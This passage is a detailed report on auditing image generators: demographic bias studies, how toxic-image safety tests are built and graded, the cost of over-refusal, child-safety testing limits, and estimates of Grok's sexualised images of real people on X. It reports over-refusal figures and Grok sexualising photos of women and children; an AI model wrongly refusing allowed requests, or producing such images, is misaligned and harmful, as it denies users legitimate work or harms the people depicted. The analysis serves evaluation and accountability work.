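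There is much less evidence on caste. Maurya and colleagues point out that a Hindi prompt about a person's background may carry caste associations that English prompts about income do not. They used only English prompts, so the link they found between income and skin colour may not hold in Hindi, and it can't replace a test of caste.

### Whether models are improving

*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how bias has changed over time. It covers 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024. General-purpose models became less biased over that period, while models tuned for art or anime became more biased.

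Vice and colleagues tested the models on objects rather than people. They prompted each model for 100 random objects, such as an apple on a table, and generated three images of each. A model scored worse if it left the object out, added things the prompt hadn't requested, or kept adding the same things. By this measure, an anime model that draws the same character whatever the prompt is very biased, though its users may want exactly that. Vice and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that social biases are one form of a model's broader biases. But a model could improve on this measure and still draw every surgeon as a man.

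The improvement was also uneven. On the combined score, where lower is better, Stable Diffusion improved from −1.64 with version 1.4 to −1.69 with version 2.1, worsened to −1.45 with SDXL, and then improved to −1.77 with version 3.5 Large.

SDXL appears in three of these audits, and each gives a different impression of it:

| Audit | What it measured | Result for SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Weinmann and colleagues | Women among images of "a person" | 88% |
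| Weinmann and colleagues | Women among images of "a competent person" | 0% |
| Park and colleagues | Stereotyped parts in scenes with two people | Close to zero |
| Vice and colleagues | Missing, unrequested or repetitive objects | Worse than the version from 2022 |

The near-zero result is the most misleading. Park and colleagues attribute it to SDXL following instructions poorly. SDXL and another open model, FLUX.1-dev, assigned the role to neither person in 93.6% of cases because they often failed to draw the scene at all. A newer model that can draw the truck driver, the optometrist and the failure will score as more biased, even if the older model had learned the same association. This helps explain how Vice and colleagues could find progress while audits from 2026 find plenty of bias. Following prompts better improves a model's score on a measure based on missing objects, but it also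 lets the model draw stereotypes that earlier models couldn't.

Prompts also make a large difference. In OpenAI's evaluation, 86% of DALL·E 3's images of individuals showed men, compared with 52% of its portraits of "a person" in Weinmann and colleagues' study. Comparing the first figure with a newer model's result on the second prompt would therefore show an apparent improvement caused by the change of prompt.

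Newer models may also be losing other kinds of variety. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser et al., 2026) found that recent models "collapse to a narrow, aesthetic-centric distribution", which covers less of the range of real photographs. This shows that more realistic images aren't necessarily more representative, but the study didn't examine demographics, so it doesn't show that the people depicted have become less varied.

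Two comparisons of older and newer models on the same prompts had opposite results. OpenAI's 2025 comparison found that GPT-4o's default outputs were more varied than DALL·E 3's, especially in race. In IMPLICIT-Bench, GPT Image 2 produced stronger stereotypes than the much older Stable Diffusion 3. There is evidence that OpenAI improved its defaults from DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o, but not that image models in general are becoming fairer.

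### Whether the images change what people believe

Much of the concern about skewed images rests on the idea that they shape viewers' beliefs. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki tested this with four survey experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). Participants answered questions about each of six generated images, then an overall question. In the first experiment, the images showed chefs, dietitians or journalists, and participants judged each person's age, gender and race.

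People who had seen images from SDXL-Inc, a version of SDXL adjusted to produce more inclusive images, gave less biased answers to all four questions than people who had seen no images. Describing the images as the work of an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference. Labelling images as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to cancel their effect on stereotypes.

The experiments show that a few pictures can change people's answers within a single survey, but they are much weaker evidence of a lasting change in belief. Participants had just recorded the race and gender of six people in the same job, so some may have answered from that fresh memory or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Researchers would need to question the same people again weeks later to learn whether the effect lasts, and measure decisions, such as whom people shortlist for a job, to learn whether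 it matters.

Weinmann and colleagues cite work by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which people who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased in their own judgements. They also cite an earlier finding that pictures that contradict a stereotype can reduce gender bias, and evidence that users often don't notice bias in generated images.

Weinmann and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which biased images strengthen stereotypes, people then make and share more biased images, and developers train the next models on them. Experiments give some support to the first step, but Weinmann and colleagues acknowledge that the full circle is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much generated images add to the stereotypes that people already see in films, advertising and the news.

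### What developers publish

OpenAI published figures on gender, race and skin tone with its GPT-4o image generator in March 2025. Its safety cards for Images 2.0, from April 2026, and Images 2.5, from that September, give no figures on who appears in the images. On its *Deployment safety* page, OpenAI describes the card for Images 2.6 as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance, but the description does not mention bias.

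The safety tests in the 2.0 and 2.5 cards can't fill this gap. The categories in the 2.5 card range from sexual content to extremism and self-harm, but none covers who appears in the images.

Outside researchers can do some of this work, but they are usually at least one version behind. Park and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 in a paper published in August 2026. OpenAI replaced that model in September and replaced its successor in November. The company can keep up more easily, and repeating its 2025 evaluation for every release would show whether the defaults are getting better or worse.

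## Testing a system for toxic images before release

OpenAI's recent safety cards report how often its systems return pictures that break the company's content policy. To produce such a figure, a tester defines what counts as toxic, collects prompts, runs them through the system and grades the results. Choices at any of these steps can change the figure more than a real difference between two systems does.

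### What counts as toxic

Most policies include similar categories of toxic image. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) draws on regulations and the rules of companies such as Midjourney and Google to define six kinds: sexual, hateful, humiliating, violent, disturbing, and those showing illegal activity. OpenAI reports nine categories for Images 2.5, including separate ones for self-harm, extremism and politics.

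Some definitions depend on an image's purpose and others on its content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free tool for checking text and pictures. It defines sexual content as material "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness. Violent content is anything that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". By these definitions a diagram of a breast examination is not sexual, but a newspaper's photograph of a wounded soldier is violent, however good the reason for printing it. A product's policy therefore has to state which violent pictures it allows, and it needs similar rules for other borderline cases:

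| Request | Reason to block | Reason to allow | What should decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagram of how to check a breast for lumps | Nudity | Health education | Whether the picture is clinical or sexual |
| A news-style photograph of a shelled field hospital | Realistic injuries; could pass for a real event | History, journalism, fiction | How graphic and how realistic it is |
| A president drawn as a crying baby | Demeans a real person | Political satire | Whether it is sexual, threatening or deceptive |
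| A Nazi rally poster for a history lesson | Hateful symbols | Teaching | Whether it praises the movement |

OpenAI's 2025 policy for GPT-4o images allowed most of these in principle. It generally permitted violence in artistic or fictional work, allowed for satire of adult public figures, and accepted hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts. A grader can't apply the last rule from the finished poster alone, because a neo-Nazi group could use the same picture, so the grader also needs the prompt and any stated purpose. Even these may not be enough to identify bullying, since OpenAI acknowledges that only the target would recognize some abuse.

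*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that communities disagree about what is "not safe for work" (NSFW). Alongside an NSFW score, the paper reports the proportion of visible skin, which involves no moral judgement. An auditor can likewise record what an image shows before deciding whether the policy forbids it, so that nobody has to look at the images again if the policy changes.

### Harm nobody asked for

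A tester has to run innocent prompts to find toxic images that users didn't request, because tests of refusals use prompts that request something forbidden. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) gave an early version of Stable Diffusion the name of a country followed by "body", and generated 100 images for each country. A nudity detector flagged 35% of the images on average, and more than 75% of those for Japan. The word "body" might explain some light clothing, but every prompt contained it, so it can't explain the difference between countries. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated images from negatively worded prompts about appearance as more NSFW, whether the prompts were about men or women.

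Current systems probably fail this way much less often, which makes the failures harder to measure. If a tester generates *n* images and finds no toxic ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean images show only that the rate is probably below one in a thousand. If one in a million innocent requests produced a toxic image, a service that makes 4 billion images a week, as OpenAI does, would produce about 4,000 toxic images a week. Testers would need about three million clean images to rule out a rate above one in a million, so companies also need to monitor their systems after release.

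### Building the prompt set

*Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), the best-known early collection of test prompts. *UniSAFE* (2026) describes it as 4,703 unsafe prompts in seven categories. Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that began in 2023, asked volunteers to find prompts that look harmless but produce harmful images, which made it useful for finding failures that checking the prompt alone would miss.

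Li and colleagues criticise I2P because nobody had checked its prompts for quality. They collected prompts from large public datasets, removed duplicates and meaningless text, and had several language models vote on each prompt's category. Their test has 1,787 toxicity prompts, about 300 for each of the six kinds. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) has 6,432 prompts in six categories and 14 subcategories. Each prompt has a written explanation of the risk, so a grader knows what to look for.

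The mix of categories affects the overall score. These are the shares of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images that Li and colleagues' grader judged safe:

| Category | Safe images |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 39.1% |
| Violence | 42.8% |
| Disturbing | 47.9% |
| Humiliation | 53.2% |
| Hate | 54.3% |
| Illegal activity | 78.6% |
| Average | 52.7% |

If half the prompts had been sexual and the rest evenly divided among the other categories, the same model would have scored 47%. If half had been about illegal activity, it would have scored 63%. Readers who see only the average also can't tell that this model failed on most sexual prompts.

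A test set also needs allowed prompts, especially borderline ones, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *InGuard* (2026) includes borderline allowed prompts, which are the most likely to cause false alarms, in its RevGen test set. An AI model wrote RevGen's prompts by describing real images. The labels for pornography and gore are graded rather than just safe or unsafe, so a school and an adult art service could use the same set with different limits.

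Many systems also edit uploaded photographs, and text prompts alone can't test this ability. *UniSAFE* pairs harmless pictures with harmful instructions. A test without such pairs would miss the kind of request that led Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people.

### Running the test

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) ran five sets of prompts on seven models with all external safeguards switched off. This measures what the models tend to generate on their own, which matters for models people download and run without filters. Someone testing a product should leave all its safeguards on and record whether each request ended in a refusal, a blocked image, a harmless image or a toxic one.

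*FVH-Bench* (2026) scores whether the model refuses, whether the intended harm appears in the picture, and whether the picture would be usable for that harm. These need separate scores because a model can seem safe when it draws badly. In *T2ISafety*, SDXL had the highest safety rate for toxicity of the 15 models tested, at 82.6%, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3 scored 60.0%. Park and colleagues found that SDXL also looked unbiased in scenes with two people, largely because it failed to draw them. The same weakness may have raised its safety rate in *T2ISafety*. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of the model, scored only 51.1%.

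A fixed set of prompts can't cover everything, so companies also hire red-teamers, people who try to make the system break its rules. For GPT-4o images, OpenAI turned thousands of red-teamers' conversations into a test it could repeat automatically. It also tested the system on thousands of conversations written by software. The final system avoided unsafe output in 97.1% of the tests based on red-teamers' conversations and 97.5% of those written by software.

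A grader looking for blood or nudity would miss some harmful images that only an expert can recognise. When OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could draw infographics about making dangerous biological substances, a bioweapons specialist judged that a few were accurate enough to help a novice. The company then applied a special biological policy to every input and output.

### How graders err

For *T2ISafety*, two people labelled each image independently and a third settled any disagreement. That is slow, and looking at toxic images can harm the people who do it, so most large tests rely on safety classifiers or AI judges. Researchers often score these tools with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged images that are truly toxic, with recall:

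F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect grader scores 1. Li and colleagues compared several graders on three existing collections of images:

| Grader | UnsafeDiff (generated) | SMID (photographs) | UnsafeBench (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Multiheaded classifier | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
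| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| ImageGuard (Li and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The Multiheaded classifier did extremely well on UnsafeDiff, which came from the same researchers, but badly on the unfamiliar photographs in SMID. Part of the drop comes from a different definition of "unsafe", since SMID counts a photograph as unsafe if people rated its content as immoral. The AI judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. As with gender labels, a tester still has to check the grader by hand, because a grader that scores well on someone else's images may not do so on the tester's own.

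Even a good grader can overestimate the rate of toxic images when they are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of toxic images and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In 1,000 images from harmful prompts, of which 220 are toxic, it will flag 198 correctly and about 16 wrongly. In 100,000 images from innocent prompts, of which 100 are toxic, it will flag 90 correctly and 1,998 wrongly. The tester would then report that 2.1% of the images from innocent prompts were toxic, when only 0.1% were. People therefore need to check the flagged images in any test of innocent prompts.

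A grader may also fail to cover a whole category. OpenAI's moderation tool checks images for sexual, violent and self-harm content, but it checks only text for hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. A tester who used it alone would record no images as hateful, even if the model had produced some.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

All three safety classifiers tested in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) wrongly flagged women more often than men, by as much as 17.9 percentage points. The test photographs contained nothing NSFW, and most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. The classifier with the largest gap flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, which suggests that it had learned to associate people, and women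 in particular, with pornography. Lighter-skinned and younger people were also wrongly flagged more often.

One of the three was Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. It compares an image's embedding with those of 17 undisclosed NSFW concepts and blacks out the image if any of them is too similar. An earlier study, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), found that women accounted for 35% of the original images but 52% of those this checker labelled unsafe. The women's images may have been more sexual, so that comparison doesn't prove the checker was wrong. Leu and colleagues' test rules out that explanation by using only harmless photographs.

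Classifiers make similar mistakes with paintings. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), three classifiers all labelled the same 81 artistic nudes unsafe, and two of the three wrongly flagged female figures significantly more often than male ones.

If a classifier too readily labels pictures of women as sexual, using it as a filter will block more legitimate pictures of women, and using it to grade an image model will exaggerate how much the model sexualises them. The tester should therefore measure the classifier's false alarms separately for each group, using images that people have already judged harmless.

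### What the two filters caught in Images 2.0

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, with 3,112 images in instant mode and 6,944 in thinking mode, the filters' recall was 96.1% and 87.5% respectively, yet almost the same share of unsafe images would have reached users. That share is:

unsafe images shown = violations before filtering × (1 − recall)

Instant mode: 22.0% × 3.94% = 0.87%

Thinking mode: 6.68% × 12.5% = 0.84%

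The lower recall in thinking mode may be a side effect of the safer model. If training for thinking mode removes the most obvious violations, those that remain will be harder to spot. The results for each filter are consistent with this:

| Images that broke policy | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 685 | 464 |
| Flagged by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Flagged by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
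| Flagged by the prompt check alone | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The prompt check is weaker than the image check, but it makes different mistakes. In instant mode, it flagged 60 of the 87 unsafe images that the image check missed. That is 69%, not far below its overall success rate of 77%. Without the prompt check, the number of unsafe images shown would have risen from 27 to 87 in instant mode and from 58 to 107 in thinking mode.

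The final rates of 0.87% and 0.84% are too close to tell apart. Their margins of error are about 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, and the second is probably an underestimate because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once to get enough violations in thinking mode.

Errors by the AI judge could matter much more. Suppose it never flagged a harmless image but missed 10% of the real violations in instant mode. There would be 761 violations instead of 685. If the filters had also missed the extra 76, recall would fall to 86%, and 3.3% of the images would be unsafe and shown to the user, nearly four times the published rate. This is plausible if the judge and the filters tend to miss the same kinds of violations. Having people check some of the images that both had passed would show how serious the problem is.

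### Comparing versions

For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran one fixed set of adversarial prompts on both new models and on Images 2.0:

| System | Safe picture | Unsafe picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst seems to let through a third fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but the difference isn't statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits this design because it considers only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. If five prompts led to an unsafe picture only with the old system and two only with the new one, chance could easily explain the difference. The new models did produce significantly more safe pictures overall and needed significantly less blocking, so the evidence that the models improved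 is stronger than the evidence that users saw fewer unsafe images.

The test sets for individual categories are even smaller. OpenAI gives percentages without counts, but its figures for sexual content of 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% match one, two and four pictures out of 193. The extremism figures are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. Both new models scored 0.00% on extremism, but a system that failed on 7% of such prompts would have about a 1 in 17 chance of the same score. Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing had the highest rates, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. OpenAI does not treat this small increase as meaningful because it is not significant either.

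Rates from different test sets aren't comparable. Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 1.64% of the prompts in this test, while its own card, published five months earlier, reported that 0.87% of images were unsafe. The different prompts probably account for much of the gap, though OpenAI may also have changed the grading or the safeguards. Sunburst did slightly better than Images 2.0 on the same prompts, with a rate of 1.09%, but comparing that rate with the earlier 0.87% would wrongly suggest that safety had got worse.

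Nor can these rates be applied to ordinary traffic. The overall rate of unsafe images depends on how often people make each kind of request:

overall rate = (share of harmful requests × failure rate on them) + (share of innocent requests × failure rate on them)

Adversarial tests estimate only the failure rate on harmful requests, and only for requests like those in the test. If that rate were 1% and one in 10,000 of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images came from harmful requests, about 4,000 unsafe images a week would get through. At one in 100, it would be 400,000. OpenAI publishes neither the share of harmful requests nor the failure rate on harmless ones, so outsiders can't calculate the total number of unsafe images.

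### The cost of refusing

Stricter safeguards also block some requests that the policy allows. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation measures this by comparing two set-ups. One used only the filters on prompts and images, while the other also let ChatGPT's language model refuse a request before it reached the image generator.

| Test | Safeguards | Avoided unsafe output | Didn't refuse allowed requests |
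|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming, all topics | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Human red-teaming, violence, abuse and hate | Filters only | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 0.952 | 0.795 |
| Real-world scenarios | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

Across all topics, chat refusals cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. If each score were a share of 1,000 requests, there would be 16 fewer unsafe results and 85 more wrongful refusals, or about five for every unsafe result prevented. The problem was worst for violence, abuse and hate, where the system ended up refusing a fifth of allowed requests. Satire, war photography and history lessons fall into this group.

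Refusing some harmless requests is easier to justify when the harm prevented is severe. Refusing five harmless cartoons may be justified if it prevents one sexual deepfake of a real person, but may not be if it only prevents one zombie image that is slightly too gory.

Over-refusal rose much less on the prompts that OpenAI describes as reflecting real-world use, from 0.4% to 0.7%. Red-teamers deliberately work near the limits of the policy, so their requests are easier to misjudge than most people's. But the real-world prompts can't be a simple sample of everyday use, because they came from across the safety categories and 6.8% still led to unsafe output, more than double the rate for red-teamers' prompts. The card doesn't explain why realistic prompts produced worse results than adversarial ones.

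Another figure in the card shows why testers should publish counts. OpenAI gives a safety score of 0.999 for 25 human-written tests about illicit activities. If each test were pass-or-fail, the closest possible scores would be 0.96 and 1, so the figure may be an average of graded scores or a mistake.

The 2.0 and 2.5 cards don't report over-refusal. They count a blocked violation as a success, which is reasonable for prompts designed to cause harm, but a system that refused every request would also get the best possible result, because it would show no unsafe images. Readers can't tell from these cards whether the newer systems became safer by refusing more allowed requests. A fuller test would include allowed prompts that come close to breaking the rules, and pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they name, since a system may refuse "a Muslim family at prayer" more often than "a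 Christian family at prayer".

### Testing for child abuse imagery

Testers can't measure how often a model produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by prompting it and counting the illegal images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues explain in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) that deliberately generating such images is illegal, even to find out whether a model can. CSAM is also illegal to possess in most countries, so no standard set of test images exists. Before testing anything related, an auditor should get legal advice, including on what to do if a permitted prompt unexpectedly returns an illegal image.

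Testers can legally check some of the parts that a safeguard depends on, such as whether a system recognises children in ordinary photographs. For GPT-4o images, OpenAI tested a classifier on nearly 4,000 harmless images. It recognised 97% of the photorealistic children and 77.6% of the photorealistic adults, as OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. At launch the system didn't allow edits to photographs of children, so some adults mistaken for children couldn't edit pictures of themselves, a minor harm compared with missing a child.

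Researchers can also test a harmless stand-in. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examined whether removing children from a model's training data stops it from generating images of them. The researchers used "child wearing glasses" in place of CSAM because both combine a child with something the model may have learned separately. The best detector they tested found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions of images. The stand-in lets researchers measure whether a filter works without creating anything illegal, but nobody can confirm that a model would behave the same way with the real material.

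Kale and colleagues also call for ways to audit a model without producing images, such as examining its internal workings for signs that it can combine children with sexual content. They describe this use as unexplored, so auditors can't rely on it yet.

Detectors for CSAM can be tested directly, but only with help from an organisation that lawfully holds the material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for finding previously unknown CSAM, and their makers had published little about how well they work. OpenAI (2026) released a classifier with a detailed model card that November. It had trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data through the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

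*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal from OpenAI's classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It missed 38.7% of the images of Black children, between two and a half and four times the rate for the other groups. If the test images resemble those in real use, Black children get much less protection. Other companies haven't published comparable figures, and their classifiers may be no better. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap and say it should now find the cause and show improvement. Until OpenAI does, a platform that uses the classifier shouldn't rely on it alone, and should set its threshold using the results for the worst-served group rather than the average.

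## Measuring harm in a public service: sexualised images from Grok

Pre-release tests can't show how much harm a system does in public use, and outsiders can seldom find out, since most people generate images in private. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, was an exception because users could send it requests in public posts and it posted its pictures in reply. When people began using it to remove the clothes from photos of strangers, researchers could collect the pictures and count them.

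### From the editing feature to the restrictions

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok. Many of the sexualised images that followed were edited photographs, not images generated from text alone. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical requests. Some users made these requests in replies to women who had posted pictures of themselves.

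Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. X added further limits on 14 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. X said that nobody could now use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

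These limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Their presence there doesn't prove that Grok could still make such images, but guides to getting round the limits were also circulating openly.

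### Reworking the three million

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it labelled 12,995 of them as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts, which the Center scaled up to all 4.6 million images from those eleven days:

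12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is only about 30,000 images either way.

Labelling errors could easily matter more than sampling error. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless images and missed no sexualised ones, the true share would be (0.65 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 63%. The estimate would fall by about 85,000 images, nearly three times the sampling margin.

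The definition of a sexualised image can affect the total even more than sampling error. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's joke picture of himself would count. If a stricter definition excluded a fifth of the flagged images, the total would drop by 600,000, which is twenty times the sampling margin.

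The estimate for children is based on far fewer images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, or 0.5% of the sample. Each represents about 230 images on X, which gives a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 82 to 123 for the count, or about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total.

Even a low rate of false alarms could also inflate this figure. If the labelling wrongly placed one in a thousand of the other images in this category, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. Checking every flagged image by hand would catch obvious errors, but it wouldn't find children the tool had missed, and nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by sight.

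*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the result as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, not the minimum. The Center's definition also includes edited pictures of children in swimsuits, whether or not they legally count as CSAM.

### Why The New York Times counted fewer

Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the 4.4 million images. They used two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. They then checked a selection by hand.

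This is 1.2 million fewer than the Center's figure, but the two estimates mostly agree. The Center's two extra days added only about 0.2 million images of any kind. Most of the gap is because the Center also counted images of men and children. The Independent reports that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, which is close to the other estimate of 1.8 million.

A third estimate also fits. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (5 January 2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 43%.

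| Source | Share of images, all people | Share of images, women |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 65% | Up to 43% |
| Conger and colleagues | Not estimated | 41% |
| AI Forensics | 53% | About 43% |

The New York Times reached a figure for women similar to the Center's, using its own data and tools. The agreement is reassuring because the Center is not a neutral party. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the definitions differ. The newspaper's article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content meant to arouse, whereas the Center counted any swimwear as sexualised.

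The remaining disagreement is mainly about men. Images of people other than women make up at least 22% of the Center's sample but only about 10% of AI Forensics'. Musk's picture may have prompted more bikini pictures of men in the days after AI Forensics collected its images. The figure of 1.8 million images of women is therefore the better single number to use, since it depends less on how joke pictures are classified.

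Conger and colleagues compare this with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison conveys how fast Grok worked, but it is between sexual videos and still images, some of which show people in swimwear.

### What public posts can't show

Neither estimate could establish whether the people shown had consented, and the Center didn't say how many images lacked consent, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Users' requests are better evidence on consent than the images. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian. That proportion can't simply be applied to the three million images, because it describes requests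 in a much smaller collection.

Copyleaks, a company that makes AI detection software, tried to count only nonconsensual sexualised images. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks found about one a minute in the images it observed on 31 December. The Center's average was 190 sexualised images a minute over eleven days. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and the two figures use different definitions and cover different images, so the true rate of nonconsensual images could be far from both.

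The two large estimates were made without the prompts, so they can't be used to separate edited photographs from pictures generated from text alone, or to identify cases where a user made an innocent request and Grok sexualised the person anyway. Refused requests leave no picture to count, so the Center's 65% is a share of posted images, not the rate at which Grok complied with sexual requests. Estimating that rate would require a sample of requests, each matched to its result.

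The number of victims is also unknown. One woman might appear in hundreds of the images, and another in only one.

Private output is missing altogether. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, found that people had used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, June 2026) cites a report that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that traffic could be fictional or consensual, so the figure doesn't measure abuse, but it does suggest that the public posts were only part of Grok's sexual output.

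### The company's account

In January, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity, and pointed to its new restrictions. Neither X nor xAI answered questions from The New York Times. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since defended its safeguards. According to AiSeek's *Virginia suit cites more than 20,000 images of children* (2026), the company's safety team said it blocked sexual prompts, and its head of AI policy told a New York City Council hearing that the company had appropriate controls.

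Virginia and Oregon dispute this in lawsuits they filed against SpaceX in November 2026. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety and of promoting a "spicy mode" without adequate protections. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

xAI has also put responsibility on users. In July it sued one over child abuse images made with Grok while facing a lawsuit over the same problem, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Users who requested such images are responsible for what they did, but that doesn't excuse the company. The sharp fall in images after 8 January shows that X could have limited the harm sooner.

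### National regulators

Several countries banned Grok in January, according to the AFP report carried by LexisNexis. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that investigated or took regulatory action.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. According to the latest update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), dated 14 October, the case is still open and Ofcom has not yet decided whether there are grounds for a provisional finding against X.

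In its October update, Ofcom also narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and CSAM. Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without an age check, but X fixed this, and the fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom has therefore set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, though it may return to them. It plans another update before the end of the year.

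### The European Union

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the case will examine whether X did this for Grok. The Commission had announced no decision by early December.

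Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or related closely enough that X had to assess it. If the Commission disagreed, platforms could avoid scrutiny of a risky tool by leaving it out of their reports. Even a decision against X would have limited reach, because the Act covers AI tools built into a platform but may not cover standalone nudification apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

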